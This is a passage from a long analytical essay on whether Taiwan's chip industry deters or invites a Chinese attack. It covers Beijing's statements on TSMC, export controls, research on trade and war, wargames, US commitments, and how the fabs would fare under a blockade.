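Chinese officials have been more careful. In December 2021, the Taiwan Affairs Office, which handles the Chinese government's relations with the island, published a full-page rebuttal of the broken nest proposal on its website. The government's 2022 white paper on Taiwan bases its case for unification on nationhood. In the translation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, the preamble calls unification "indispensable for the realization of China's rejuvenation" and a historic mission of the Communist Party.

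When spokespeople for China's Taiwan Affairs Office do mention TSMC, they usually tell Taiwanese listeners that Washington is robbing them. In January 2025 Chen Binhua said that some Americans saw the company as meat on a chopping block, to be destroyed if they could not have it (Global Times, *TSMC 'a piece of meat on the chopping block'*, 2025). A month later the office accused Taipei of handing its chip industry to the United States as a "souvenir" (The Edge Malaysia, *China says Taiwan seeks to give away chip industry to US*). Chen had earlier warned that Taiwan would probably be abandoned once it lost its place in global supply chains (China Daily, 2024), an argument close to the silicon shield theory but used to frighten Taiwanese people rather than reassure them.

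Beijing presents Taiwan's technology as one of the benefits of unification. *China again touts benefits of union with Taiwan, Taipei rebuffs* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Internazionale, says Chen promised in April 2026 that peaceful unification would combine China's huge market with Taiwan's strengths in "science, technology, and talent". A government that talks this way presumably sees some value in having TSMC, but that value would not necessarily justify an invasion.

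Nobody of Chen Wenling's standing seems to have repeated her call in 2025 or 2026. Pekingnology's April 2026 commentary *Beijing Is Not Rushing Reunification* presents Xi Jinping's meeting that month with Cheng Li-wun, who chairs Taiwan's opposition Kuomintang, as a signal of patience and step-by-step progress. Chinese writing about the chip embargo tends to recommend building more at home. A 2023 essay, also translated by CSIS, urges China to concentrate its resources on a domestic production chain and use its huge market as leverage.

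All of this is weak evidence of what China's leaders intend. If they did want TSMC, they would have good reasons not to say so, because announcing it would push Taiwan to prepare to disable the fabs and make talk of a family reunion sound false. Official silence is therefore to be expected whether or not they want TSMC. Chen Wenling's speech shows that someone with access to the planning bureaucracy could publicly recommend seizing the company, but it doesn't show that anyone who commands troops agreed.

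Swaine's *Recent Chinese Views on the Taiwan Issue* (2021) reports that the foundations of official policy had not changed under Xi. But a growing number of non-authoritative writers thought peaceful unification would probably require non-violent coercion, backed by enough military power to deter the United States. Quoting only those writers would overstate how much Beijing's policy had changed.

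### The claim is older than the chips

The main objection to both motives is that Beijing wanted Taiwan decades before TSMC opened in 1987. In early 1949 Mao Zedong told Stalin's envoy, Anastas Mikoyan, that Taiwan was indisputably Chinese territory and would take longer to deal with than Tibet. *歷史的回顧*, a Chinese history of the dispute by 王, recounts that the Communists later planned to take the island in the second half of 1950, but the Korean War broke out and the US Seventh Fleet moved into the strait.

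McKinney thinks this objection "misunderstands deterrence". He agrees that China's reasons for wanting Taiwan are old, but argues that it has not invaded because, for 75 years, the losses would have outweighed the gains. Chips have been part of that balance for about 25 years. China has more to gain from war if it expects to capture working fabs than if it expects to lose computing power.

The events of 1950 support his view more than his critics', because they suggest that a government's long-held ambition is a poor guide to when it will act. Mao's claim to Taiwan did not change that summer, but his odds of taking the island fell, and the invasion never happened.

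McKinney's reply shows that chips can matter, but not how much. The purely commercial gain from seizing the fabs seems limited. TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $46.7 billion, or about $187 billion at an annual rate, while China's economy produces roughly $20 trillion a year. Even if China captured every fab intact and kept every customer, which is very unlikely, TSMC's revenue would equal only about 1 percent of Chinese output. A long war and severe sanctions could easily cost more than that.

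The strategic value might be much larger, because the newest chips run AI models and weapons as well as phones, and market prices don't reflect what a government would pay for them in a confrontation. But a leader who cared that much about computing power would also have to consider whether the fabs would run without foreign machines and parts. As in the worked example, chips could plausibly decide a close choice but would be unlikely to lead China to war by themselves. McKinney describes his examples as suggestive and calls the effect of threatening the fabs marginal.

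### Do export controls make an attack more likely?

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted access to advanced chips and the machines that make them for all of China, rather than for individual companies. *Semiconductors*, an overview by the German China-research institute MERICS, estimates that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC is roughly five years behind TSMC, based on when each first made 7-nanometre chips. Without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, SMIC may struggle to make much more advanced chips.

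McKinney argues that these controls undermine deterrence, partly because a war would not cost China access to chips it already cannot buy. He adds that the controls push Chinese firms to find substitutes, which further reduces their dependence on Taiwan. If the substitutes fail, China's leaders may conclude that they can catch up only by taking Taiwan's industry by force. Chen Wenling's speech closely matches this last step, because she said sanctions should trigger the seizure.

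The argument is strong, but it includes only the ways each outcome could make war more likely. If China learns to make good chips at home, which Washington is trying to prevent, it will lose less in a war but also have less reason to want TSMC. The dangerous case is failure, because China will already have lost access to TSMC and will still want the fabs.

McKinney also overstates how much the controls have driven China's self-reliance. China set up its state chip fund in 2014 and has since put more than 686 billion yuan (about €87.5 billion) into the industry, by MERICS's count. The "Made in China 2025" plan set targets of 40 percent domestic production by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025, and according to ISDP, China reached the first only in 2022. Kuanchu Chou, a political economist in Taipei, told Domino Theory that China wants self-sufficiency more than it wants access to the best technology.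 If so, China would have reduced its dependence even without the controls, though more slowly.

The controls also cover only part of the trade. China can still buy older chips from Taiwan and many of the processors for the phones it assembles, and these make up much of the trade a war would interrupt. In January 2026 Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200, an AI chip a generation behind Blackwell, under strict conditions. By McKinney's reasoning, such sales should slightly restore the deterrent because they give China something to lose again, though they also give it more computing power.

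That is where the defence of the controls begins. Their purpose is to slow China's progress in AI and modern weapons, and a weaker Chinese military is less likely to win. This is deterrence by denial, bought at the price of some deterrence by punishment. The formula gives a feel for the exchange. Take again the case where an attack is worth −5, and suppose the controls cut China's wartime chip loss from 10 to 4. The attack is now worth +1, and China goes ahead. To get back to −5, the controls would also have to lower China's chance of winning from 50 to 44 percent. (The numbers are invented, as before, and the example leaves out any hope of capturing fabs.)

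Even six percentage points may be a lot to expect from chip controls over a few years. Many missiles and ships run on older chips that China makes itself. The benefit is more likely to come slowly, through AI used in planning, intelligence and cyber operations, whereas the loss of leverage begins as soon as the sales stop. McKinney's argument is stronger if war is a danger mainly in the next few years. The controls look easier to defend if the danger is mainly in the 2030s, provided China has not caught up by then.

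### How likely officials think an attack is

American intelligence agencies judged in their March 2026 annual threat assessment that China's leaders had no current plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and no fixed timetable for unification. In its December 2025 report on the Chinese armed forces, the Pentagon wrote that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, proposed an extra $40 billion of defence spending in November 2025 and warned that Beijing aimed to be ready to take the island by force by 2027. These judgements are compatible, because China could be ready for a war by 2027 without having decided to start one.

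Beijing rejects American talk of a military threat. In April 2026 Chen Binhua called it "a complete distortion of the facts", Taiwan News reported.

Numerical estimates of the chance of an attack are rare and mostly come from former officials. Carl Ford, a former head of intelligence at the US State Department, put the chance that China would choose force at under 25 percent over the next 10 to 15 years. He is quoted in *台海兩岸博弈*, a 2023 essay in a Hong Kong journal. He cited the difficulty of an amphibious landing and the harm a war would do to China whether it won or lost.

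When American officials mention chips, they generally do so to explain why Taiwan matters to the United States. The White House's National Security Strategy of December 2025 attributes the focus on Taiwan partly to its dominance of chipmaking, but mostly to its position between Northeast and Southeast Asia. Julien Oeuillet, a journalist in Taiwan, had earlier argued similarly in the Taipei Times that Washington has wanted to keep the island out of Communist hands since 1945, and would still want to if Taiwan had an economy like Guam's.

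Some politicians describe the fabs as a restraint on Beijing. In July 2024, while running for president, Donald Trump told Bloomberg that China's leaders would be reluctant to shell the island because they "don't want to lose all those chip plants". He called the plants the apple of Xi's eye. McKinney, who quotes the interview, thinks this may be an overstatement. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, also said in an interview transcript on archive.tw that the island's indispensable position protects it, citing democracy and cybersecurity alliances as well as chips. Trump's remark can support either side of the debate, because a leader who values the plants that highly has reason both to avoid damaging them and to want control of them.

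## Does economic dependence prevent wars or bring in defenders?

Political scientists have debated how trade affects war for more than a century, and a few have recently studied chips. Most of the research is about whether a country holds back from attacking a supplier it needs. Much less is about whether other customers defend the supplier, so the best evidence on that part of the silicon shield is American policy towards Taiwan since 1950.

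### Trade and conflict across many countries

Countries that trade more with each other fight less, on average. This correlation does little by itself to prove that trade prevents conflict, because countries on good terms also trade more. Wesseler (2024) tried to isolate the effect of trade by using the distances between countries by air and by sea, which affect the cost of trade but do not change when relations between two governments worsen. Wesseler measured dependence as the amount that trade with one country adds to another's real wages. Larger gains from trade led to closer political alignment, and greater dependence was associated with fewer sanctions and military disputes.

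This finding supports the idea behind the shield, but it is an average over many pairs of countries. Very few of those pairs include a government that claims all of the other's territory. If China cares far more about Taiwan than most governments care about their disputes, the average effect will overstate how much trade restrains Beijing.

Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, accept that economic ties discourage war but argue that the usual account of the silicon shield "gets the mechanism wrong". They point out that a valuable factory is by itself a reason to invade. In their view, China is deterred because TSMC needs ASML's machines, the German lasers and optics inside them, American design software and Japanese chemicals. They call this network the "silicon testudo", after the formation in which Roman soldiers interlocked their shields. If TSMC could make its chips using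 only Taiwanese inputs, they argue, China could seize the fabs, run them and take the lead in the industry.

Pham and Scholten's evidence comes from a longer study, *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), which covers all international crises and asks why some escalated and others did not. It uses qualitative comparative analysis, in which researchers record whether each crisis had certain features, such as heavy ordinary trade between the two sides or shared supply chains. They then group crises with the same combination of features and look for combinations that consistently ended the same way. Pham and Scholten conclude that shared supply chains are "on the whole" pacifying and should deter escalation far more strongly than ordinary trade does.

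The method identifies combinations of conditions and does not estimate how many wars a given amount of trade prevents, so the result cannot supply a value for China's chip losses in the worked example. Starting from crises also leaves out disputes that trade kept from becoming crises. Because complex supply chains mostly date from the past few decades, few crises can have involved anything like TSMC. The paper includes a case study of chips and relations between Taipei, Beijing and Washington, but the case can only illustrate the argument, since China has not attacked and nobody knows whether chips are the reason.

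In the worked example, their mechanism lowers G, the value of captured fabs. If G falls from 20 to zero, the payoff from an attack falls from +5 to −5 and China is deterred. But this only removes a reason to attack, and the foreign suppliers add a further deterrent only if China still buys things from them that it would lose in a war. It already cannot buy EUV machines. The suppliers also don't weaken the cut-off motive, because a network that needs every member is easy to break by removing one. Pham and Scholten answer that a blockade would give other countries strong reasons to restrict China's chip industry further, and that this threat can deter Beijing if governments make clear in advance what would trigger it. This is plausible but relies on governments acting together.

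Pham and Scholten also think that broad export controls are a mistake, because they push China to replace the suppliers that restrain it. They concede that someone who expects war soon might prefer to keep the technological edge. McKinney's criticism of the controls, by contrast, is strongest if war is near. The two arguments differ because they concern different kinds of dependence. China loses its stake in TSMC's newest chips as soon as it can no longer buy them, whereas its need for foreign machines and software declines slowly. Pham and Scholten cite assessments that China will not have a working EUV machine before 2030.

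### Do customers become allies?

*Fab-ricating Friends* (Hsu 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, used data from 2003 to 2024 to test whether countries that depend more on Taiwanese chips side more with the United States and its partners in the UN General Assembly. Hsu found that more dependent countries did tend to side more with them. However, a rich American ally with a large electronics industry would probably buy Taiwanese chips and vote with Washington even if dependence had no effect on its votes. When Hsu compared each country with itself over time, much of the relationship disappeared.

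Hsu then tried to isolate changes in dependence that came from worldwide shifts in the chip trade rather than from a country's own politics. Where this technique gave credible results, countries that became more dependent on Taiwan moved slightly away from the American bloc, if they moved at all. The pattern was the same in the trade category that contains TSMC's most advanced logic chips.

The thesis offers a sensible explanation. A former Taiwanese minister, the foreign ministry and several senior officials all described a deliberate policy of not using chips to pressure other countries. If a government doesn't expect to lose its chip supply over a UN vote, it has no reason to change that vote.

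However, a UN vote commits a country to little, and Taiwan is not a UN member. A country might ignore its chip supply when voting on a routine resolution and still send ships or impose sanctions if a war cut that supply off. Hsu's results are a reason to doubt that buying chips makes countries generally loyal to Taiwan's side. They don't show whether the United States would fight, because the thesis measures how closely other countries follow the United States.

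### Two wargames

In a strategy game by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2022), a Washington think tank, the United States and China had both failed to end their reliance on Taiwan's leading-edge chips. Three TSMC facilities then stopped work during a political crisis. The company's engineers found corrupted code but could not tell whether a software failure or a cyberattack had caused it, and production stayed down for two months. According to The Japan Times (2022), the researchers said such a crisis could halt the world economy and provoke a military confrontation.

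The designers wrote the stoppage into the game, so the game is not evidence of how likely one is. But it illustrates a danger that the silicon shield theory leaves out. If many countries depend on a few chip plants, an accident at one can look like an attack, and Washington might have to respond before anyone knew the cause.

Most wargames are one-off exercises like this, but researchers can run SIGNAL many times under different conditions and compare what the players do. The University of California, Berkeley and two American national laboratories developed it to study nuclear escalation. Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues report in *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* that thousands of people have played it in hundreds of games.

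Keenan Harris adapted the game SIGNAL to chips for *Taiwanese Silicon Shield* (2026), a doctoral dissertation at Salve Regina University. The new version, "SIGNAL: Silicon Shield", looks at how changes in the chip supply chain affect stability among nuclear-armed countries. Concentrating production in one place could significantly affect military posturing and nuclear escalation. In Harris's preliminary analysis, the shield delayed the failure of deterrence but made failure more likely in later rounds. Harris argues that dependence raises the stakes, so players may feel compelled to use force to secure the chips or deny them to someone else.

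A shield that delays war but later raises the risk can be good or bad overall. In an invented example, the chance of war without the shield is 10 percent in each of five rounds. With the shield, it is 2 percent in the first round, then 4, 10, 18 and 25 percent. After three rounds, the chance that war has broken out is 15 percent with the shield and 27 percent without it, so the shield would look like a success. After five rounds, the chance is 48 percent with the shield and 41 percent without it.

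The pattern is only weak evidence for the suspicion that a shield can work for decades and then fail suddenly. Players in a game do not risk their own cities or careers, and no one knows how many years a round represents.

### Why expected trade may matter more than current trade

International relations scholars often divide into liberals, who think trade gives countries a reason to keep the peace, and realists, who worry that a country dependent on others is vulnerable to them. *A Discussion on Geopolitical Risk of Taiwan Semiconductor Industry* (2023), a preprint on the American Political Science Association's server, argues that dependence does not guarantee peace under either theory. It says liberals ignore the fear of being cut off, and realists play down how much trade can restrain aggression. It warns that China and the United States could fight despite their close ties in chips if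 they expect more trade wars and technology restrictions.

The American political scientist Dale Copeland built a theory around those expectations. In Pham and Scholten's summary, dependence preserves peace only while leaders expect to keep getting the markets and resources they need. Leaders whose country depends heavily on trade may choose war if they expect to lose that trade. Japan is the standard example. In 1941 the United States, Japan's main oil supplier, cut off sales, and within months Japan set out to seize the oilfields of what is now Indonesia.

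The core of the theory fits in one line. If a country gains b a year while trade stays open, loses c a year when someone cuts it off, and thinks trade will stay open with probability s, then the yearly value it expects from trade is

s × b − (1 − s) × c

The table gives illustrative results for a very dependent country (b = 4, c = 10) and a less dependent one (b = 1, c = 2).

| Chance that trade stays open | Very dependent country | Less dependent country |
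|---|---|---|
| 90% | +2.6 | +0.7 |
| 70% | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| 50% | −3.0 | −0.5 |

Current trade is the same in every row. When the outlook is good, the very dependent country has much more reason to keep the peace, and when the outlook is bad, it has much more reason to take a risk. Trade statistics for a single year therefore cannot show whether dependence is making a country cautious or desperate.

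China's expectations about access to chip technology have been unstable. Pham and Scholten report that Washington lifted limits on chip design software in July 2025 and has since cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. Other governments have also become warier of relying on foreign suppliers. *How Economic Interdependence Shapes International Security*, from the University of California research institute IGCC, lists the United States, Japan, the European Union, South Korea, Australia and Taiwan among those that have reconsidered their trade policies for security reasons since 2021.

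But a country that expects to lose its supply can learn to do without it instead of fighting for it. This reduces c, and China seems to be choosing this course. Sherry Hsiao reports in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* that Chinese regulators are considering a proposal to stop companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from having advanced chips made abroad, including at TSMC. Hsiao points out that this would be an odd policy for a government that planned to seize TSMC's fabs. The proposal also fits poorly with the desperate buyer in Copeland's theory, at least while Beijing believes its own chip industry will succeed.

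### 1914, Kuwait and Russian gas

Britain was Germany's best customer in 1913, and the two countries were at war the next year, so heavy trade does not rule out a great-power war. It may even unsettle the politics that decide whether a war begins. In *World Economic Expansion and National Security in Pre–World War I Europe*, Rowe starts from the observation that changes in trade redistribute income within a country, which strains old political alignments and makes new coalitions possible.

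Taiwan's situation differs from that of Europe in 1914 in ways that might make the shield stronger. Most of the goods that European countries bought from one another had other suppliers, and no single company's closure could have crippled a continent's industry. No government had nuclear weapons then, either. However, China has a long-standing claim to Taiwan, which gives it a reason to attack that Germany did not have against Britain.

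Kuwait, the source of Addison's original comparison, is the clearest case of a valuable export helping to bring in defenders. The United States had more than five months to assemble its forces in neighbouring Saudi Arabia before it attacked the Iraqi army. Taiwan is an island, and American ships and aircraft would have to get past Chinese missiles to reach it. Saudi Arabia and other producers also replaced most of the missing oil within months, but nobody could replace TSMC's chips that quickly. The difficulty of replacing them gives the United States a stronger reason to prevent an attack on Taiwan than it had to prevent one on Kuwait. Rescuing Taiwan after an attack would be much harder than rescuing Kuwait was, and it might not restore the chip supply.

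Russia supplied over 40 percent of the European Union's imported gas in 2021 and invaded Ukraine the following February. Pham and Scholten use Russian energy as evidence that extensive trade is not enough to prevent a war, because Russia redirected its exports with "manageable disruption". Russia could do this with oil, which travels by tanker, but much less easily with gas, because most of it reached Europe through pipelines that could not be turned towards Asia. In 2023 the state gas company, Gazprom, reported its first annual loss in more than two decades. Either President Vladimir Putin did not expect this loss or he thought Ukraine was worth it, and either possibility weakens the case that economic losses would deter an attack on Taiwan.

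In 2022 Russia, the attacker, sold gas to the European countries most likely to help Ukraine. Taiwan, by contrast, would be the country under attack, and it sells chips to both China, its possible attacker, and the United States, its possible defender. China's rare earths, metals needed for magnets and many electronic parts, are a closer match for Russia's gas, and China has already restricted their export in disputes with the United States. Other countries' dependence on Taiwan may give them a reason to defend it, while their dependence on China may deter them. Dependence on Russian gas did not stop European governments from arming Ukraine, but they were slow to ban the gas, and some of it kept flowing through Ukraine itself until the end of 2024.

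### American commitments before chips

The United States protected Taiwan long before the island made anything that Americans could not buy elsewhere. It signed a mutual defence treaty with Taiwan's government in 1954. When Chinese guns shelled the Taiwanese-held island of Kinmen in 1958, American warships escorted the supply convoys. Taiwan's main exports at the time were sugar and rice. The treaty lapsed at the start of 1980, after Washington had recognised Beijing. President Bill Clinton still sent two aircraft carrier groups towards the island during the missile crisis of 1996, when TSMC was nine years old and well behind Intel.

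American support for Taiwan wavered in 1950, though Julien Oeuillet's article in the Taipei Times treats it as constant since 1945. In January 1950 President Harry Truman announced that the United States would not give military aid to the Chinese Nationalist forces on Taiwan. He reversed himself in June, when North Korea invaded the South and the island became important to a wider war. American protection therefore depended on how Washington saw its interests, even without chips, and chips could change that view as the Korean War did.

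Oeuillet's better point is that Taiwan might lose its lead in chips, or some other technology might become more important, whereas its location will stay the same. A defence commitment based mainly on chips would last only as long as TSMC's lead.

### What American leaders say they would defend

The White House's *2025 National Security Strategy* (2025) ranks Taiwan's location above its chips. It cites the island's position between Northeast and Southeast Asia and the access it gives to the Second Island Chain, an arc of islands that runs from Japan through Guam. It also connects that position to the South China Sea, which carries a third of the world's shipping. The strategy calls deterring a conflict over Taiwan "a priority" and says the United States will build a military able to deny aggression anywhere in the First Island Chain, the line of islands closer to China that includes Japan,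 Taiwan and the Philippines. It adds that American forces "cannot, and should not have to, do this alone".

The same strategy uses stronger language about oil and gas. It says America "will always have core interests" in keeping Gulf energy out of an outright enemy's hands. It never describes Taiwanese chips that way, even though the United States now exports more energy than it imports and makes very few leading AI chips. Officials negotiate such wording among themselves, and it may not predict much, but on paper the case for defending a supplier, as the United States defended Kuwait, is still stronger for the Gulf than for Taiwan.

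Critics disagree about what the strategy's language on Taiwan means. The Jamestown Foundation's *Taiwan's Cautious Optimism on U.S. National Security Strategy* counts eight mentions of Taiwan, more than of any country except China and Russia. RealClearWire's *The New National Security Strategy's Dangerous Language on Taiwan* (2026) objects that the strategy's two reasons, chips and location, are both wrong and new to American strategy documents. They may be new to such documents, but the American argument from geography dates back at least to 1950, when General Douglas MacArthur compared Taiwan to an "unsinkable aircraft carrier."

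President Donald Trump was much vaguer in 2026. *Trump Holds Taiwan's Arms, Taxes Its Chips* (Shalev, 2026) reports that he had $11 billion of weapons for Taiwan on hold when he met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May. Trump said that a war "9,500 miles away" was the last thing the United States needed. He also said that Xi had asked him about Taiwan and that he had replied, "I don't talk about it" (2paragraphs, *Trump Says He Dodged Xi’s China-Taiwan Question*, 2026). His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, went a little further and said, "There would be repercussions," which could mean anything from sanctions to war.

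Before Xi's return visit in September, American allies in Asia worried that Trump might soften support for Taiwan in exchange for an economic deal (AsiaOne, *US allies fret over how Trump might play his Taiwan hand*, 2026). No such bargain emerged. Trump said afterwards that the two had not talked about the island "too much" and that Xi "understands very much how I feel" (Chew, *Trump and Xi didn't 'talk much' about Taiwan*, 2026). American officials said their policy had not changed. The day after the summit ended, a senior Taiwanese diplomat argued that arming Taiwan served American interests partly because the island supplies the world with semiconductors, a connection Trump had not made (AsiaOne, *Arming Taiwan an important US interest, Taipei official says after Trump-Xi summit*, 2026).

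Trump's government has so far treated Taiwan's chips mainly as a matter of trade. Shalev writes that the H200 processors it cleared for Chinese buyers travel from Taiwan to China through the United States so that Washington can collect a 25 percent tariff. As of the last report, in November, the weapons were still on hold. None of this shows that Trump would stay out of a war. Joe Biden said several times as president that American forces would defend the island, while Trump has returned to the older practice of not saying whether they would. But the shield works only if Beijing believes that chips make American intervention more likely, and little that Trump said in 2026 would lead a Chinese planner to think so.

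### Would chips drag the United States into the wrong war?

Goldstein worries instead that Washington will come to care too much about Taiwan. In his November 2026 article, he welcomes TSMC's investment in American fabs but fears that it may come to look like "a large bribe" for military protection. He thinks that the new ties, together with Taipei's campaign to present itself as indispensable, could give Americans a sizeable economic stake in protecting Taiwan. They might then end up fighting China, a nuclear power, close to its own coast and over something that matters far more to China than to them.

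Fabs in Arizona should make the United States less dependent on Taiwan, as Goldstein acknowledges is the theory, so it is odd to blame them for this. He seems to worry that a company with so much money invested in America will have many political supporters there when a crisis comes.

Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy, argues that chips give Beijing little reason to invade, because captured fabs would be of little use to China without American and allied supplies. In its view, chips also give Beijing little reason to hold back if it thinks unification is otherwise at risk. It also argues that a war with China would harm the United States far more than losing the chips would, and that an American military build-up might convince Beijing that its chances were getting worse and prompt it to attack sooner. The think tank would rather ease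 tensions and use the time to find other sources of chips. It adds that faith in the silicon shield has probably helped keep Taiwan's defence spending low.

The best answer to this argument is that it compares the chips with a war that has already started, whereas a commitment to Taiwan is meant to prevent one. Suppose that China has a 10 percent chance of attacking if it knows the United States will stay out, and that losing Taiwan's chips would then do Americans 20 units of harm. The expected harm from staying out is 2 units. If a war with China would do 100 units of harm, promising to fight makes sense only if it brings the chance of an attack below 2 percent. That is a large reduction to expect from a promise, and these invented numbers favour Goldstein.

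A promise to defend Taiwan is much easier to justify if the chips are worth more. Benard and Feith, in *Taiwan Is the Key to AI Dominance*, call the island the centre of "the world's most important tech stack" and reject treating it as one more item for Trump to negotiate over with Xi. Hsiao likewise argues that the AI race has raised Taiwan's importance for Washington more than for Beijing, which wanted the island anyway. Nvidia's Vera Rubin system alone relies on 150 suppliers in Taiwan. If losing them would end the United States' lead in AI, and that loss is valued at 50 instead of 20, the expected loss from staying out rises to 5. A promise to fight is then worthwhile if it brings the chance of an attack below 5 percent.

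The disagreement depends heavily on how much American AI would suffer, and for how long, and on whether a firmer commitment would calm Beijing or alarm it. Hsiao recommends using American dependence to explain, at home and to Beijing, why stability in the strait matters, but does not call for a promise to fight.

Goldstein is probably right that chips alone would not justify a war with China, but an American president would never have to decide on chips alone. An attack on Taiwan would also threaten Japan and the Philippines, test every American alliance in Asia and put 23 million people under Beijing's rule. The chips might sway a president who was already close to fighting for those reasons, but probably not one who was determined to avoid a distant war.

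## Would the fabs keep running under a blockade or an occupation?

A fab runs day and night and depends on deliveries from several continents. TSMC uses roughly a tenth of Taiwan's electricity, and a single EUV machine draws about a megawatt. The power must also be steady, because even a split-second voltage dip can ruin wafers being processed. Fabs rinse wafers repeatedly in water far purer than drinking water, and TSMC trucked in water during the 2021 drought. Helium carries heat away from the wafers during processing, and hydrogen keeps tin from building up on the mirrors of EUV machines. The light-sensitive coatings come mostly from Japan and spoil after some months, which limits how much a fab can stockpile.

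Machines also break down, so ASML and other toolmakers keep engineers near the fabs and supply spare parts, software and remote diagnosis. According to Domino Theory, TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, once said that if a machine fails at one in the morning, Americans fix it the next day and Taiwanese engineers fix it at 2 a.m. Such fast repairs require spare parts nearby and engineers willing to come to work, and a war could leave the fabs without either.

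### How quickly fabs stop and restart

On 3 April 2024 a magnitude 7.2 earthquake struck off Taiwan's east coast, and TSMC evacuated some of its fabs. More than 70 percent of its machines were working again within ten hours, and all of them by the end of the third day. The power stayed on and the EUV machines were undamaged. TSMC scrapped some half-finished wafers and estimated its loss at about NT$3 billion, or just under $100 million.

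Losing power is much worse. During a winter storm in February 2021, the local utility cut electricity to Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, for several days. The stoppage affected about 71,000 wafers, and Samsung needed until the end of March to return to normal production. It had its suppliers' full help throughout, which a fab in a besieged Taiwan would not have.

### Twelve days of gas

Taiwan imports about 98 percent of its energy. Almost half of its electricity comes from liquefied natural gas (LNG) and another 30 percent from coal, according to *Chinese Coercion of Taiwan's Energy Lifelines* (Singleton, Montgomery and Jensen 2025), a memo for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank. LNG is hard to store because it has to stay at about −160°C. *Lights Out* (Cancian 2025), a CSIS study of a Chinese blockade, uses publicly reported stocks of 12 days of gas,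 45 days of coal and 146 days of oil. The oil helps less than the 146 days suggest, because Taiwan normally burns only 1 percent of its oil to make electricity.

A war with Iran tested part of this system in 2026 by disrupting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Qatar, which exports through the strait, is one of Taiwan's main natural gas suppliers and also produces helium. Taiwan's chipmakers bought nearly 88 percent of their imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier (Jingyue Hsiao, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, 2026). In June, Taiwan's state energy company, CPC, was still waiting for Qatari LNG and hoped for deliveries from early September if the strait reopened (Angel Liu, *Qatari LNG could reach Taiwan by September*, 2026).

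The fabs kept running. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said in April that the company had safety stocks and several suppliers of materials such as helium and hydrogen, and that it expected no near-term effect on its operations (AFP, *TSMC says war not expected to impact material supply in 'near term'*, 2026). By July the United States had become Taiwan's leading source of helium and other noble gases, and China had temporarily banned its own exports (Wang, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*, 2026). TSMC made a record profit in the third quarter (Euronews, *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter*, 2026). Because a wafer spends three months or more in the fab, many of the chips TSMC sold that quarter must have started production while Qatari supply was disrupted.

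Helium has no good substitute, but Qatar makes only about a third of the world's supply, according to TechInsights' *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update*. The American foundry GlobalFoundries expected the disruption to reduce its profit margin by only about half a percentage point per quarter. Taiwan's government faced a larger cost and proposed an extra budget of NT$607.6 billion ($19.8 billion), with nearly 70 percent for energy subsidies and investment, according to Eco-Business' *Taiwan proposes record supplementary budget*.

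In July Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, warned that a disruption to Taiwan's energy supply could devastate the world economy. Taiwan's economy ministry replied that the chip supply chain was resilient (Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026)). The Gulf war supports the ministry's claim where only one supplier is lost, because Taiwan could pay others to send more. But a blockade would turn away tankers from every country at once, which makes Gelsinger's warning look much stronger.

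### A quarantine

China might start with a quarantine, in which its coast guard inspects or turns back some ships and Beijing calls this policing its own waters. At CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025), Admiral Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, said that a quarantine, unlike a blockade, is not an act of war under international law. This makes it harder for other countries to decide when to respond.

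FDD and a Taiwanese university centre simulated such a campaign in the summer of 2025, in an exercise called "Energy Siege". In the opening scenario, the China team quietly pressed Qatar to delay gas shipments, spread rumours of blackouts and tampered with Taiwan's power grid controls. None of the other teams challenged China directly. The American team thought it could redirect replacement gas within 24 to 72 hours, but wanted Taiwanese investment in return. The Taiwan team hinted to its customers that chips might run short, which the China team could portray as holding other economies hostage.

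The Gulf war has since disrupted Qatari gas supplies much as the China team was trying to do, and chip production continued. Pressure on a single supplier is therefore unlikely to stop the fabs, but turning back most gas tankers could. Singleton and colleagues estimate that cutting LNG imports to almost nothing would halve the capacity of Taiwan's grid. The government would eventually have to choose between supplying power to homes and hospitals and supplying it to the chip industry.

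### What happened in the CSIS blockade games

The CSIS team ran 26 wargames set in 2028. In 21, the team fixed how far each side would escalate, from boarding merchant ships to a wider war, and played through 20 weeks in one-week steps. In the other five, outside players, including many retired generals and admirals, chose how far to escalate. Models then calculated which merchant ships were available, how many got through, and how the cargo affected Taiwan's electricity and economy.

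As a baseline, the team also calculated what would happen if nothing reached Taiwan. By the third week, the gas had run out and electricity production had fallen to 73 percent of normal. Most manufacturing dropped by half, but chip production continued because the model assumes that chipmakers' power supply is protected. In the ninth week, the coal ran out, electricity production fell to 24 percent of normal and chip production nearly stopped. With two more weeks of fuel and a rationing plan, chip production fell to half in week 12 and most economic activity stopped in week 18.

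The baseline estimate of nine weeks is probably optimistic. The model includes power from Taiwan's last nuclear plant, but the plant's closure in May 2025 removed about 6 percent of generating capacity. In a variant with no nuclear power, less coal and more gas and renewables, Taiwan reached the crisis stage in week 7. China could also bomb the fuel stocks, as CSIS points out in *How China Could Blockade Taiwan*. And a real government might not keep the fabs at full power while rationing electricity to voters.

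Chip exports could stop long before production does. Chips leave Taiwan by air, and the materials for making them are light enough to arrive the same way. Cancian therefore assumes that the chip trade could survive a purely naval blockade if civilian planes get waivers to carry hazardous chemicals and gases, or if military aircraft carry them. If China closed the airspace as well, exports would end on the first day. The fabs could keep making wafers for a while, but TSMC would soon run short of the South Korean high-bandwidth memory it packages with its AI processors.

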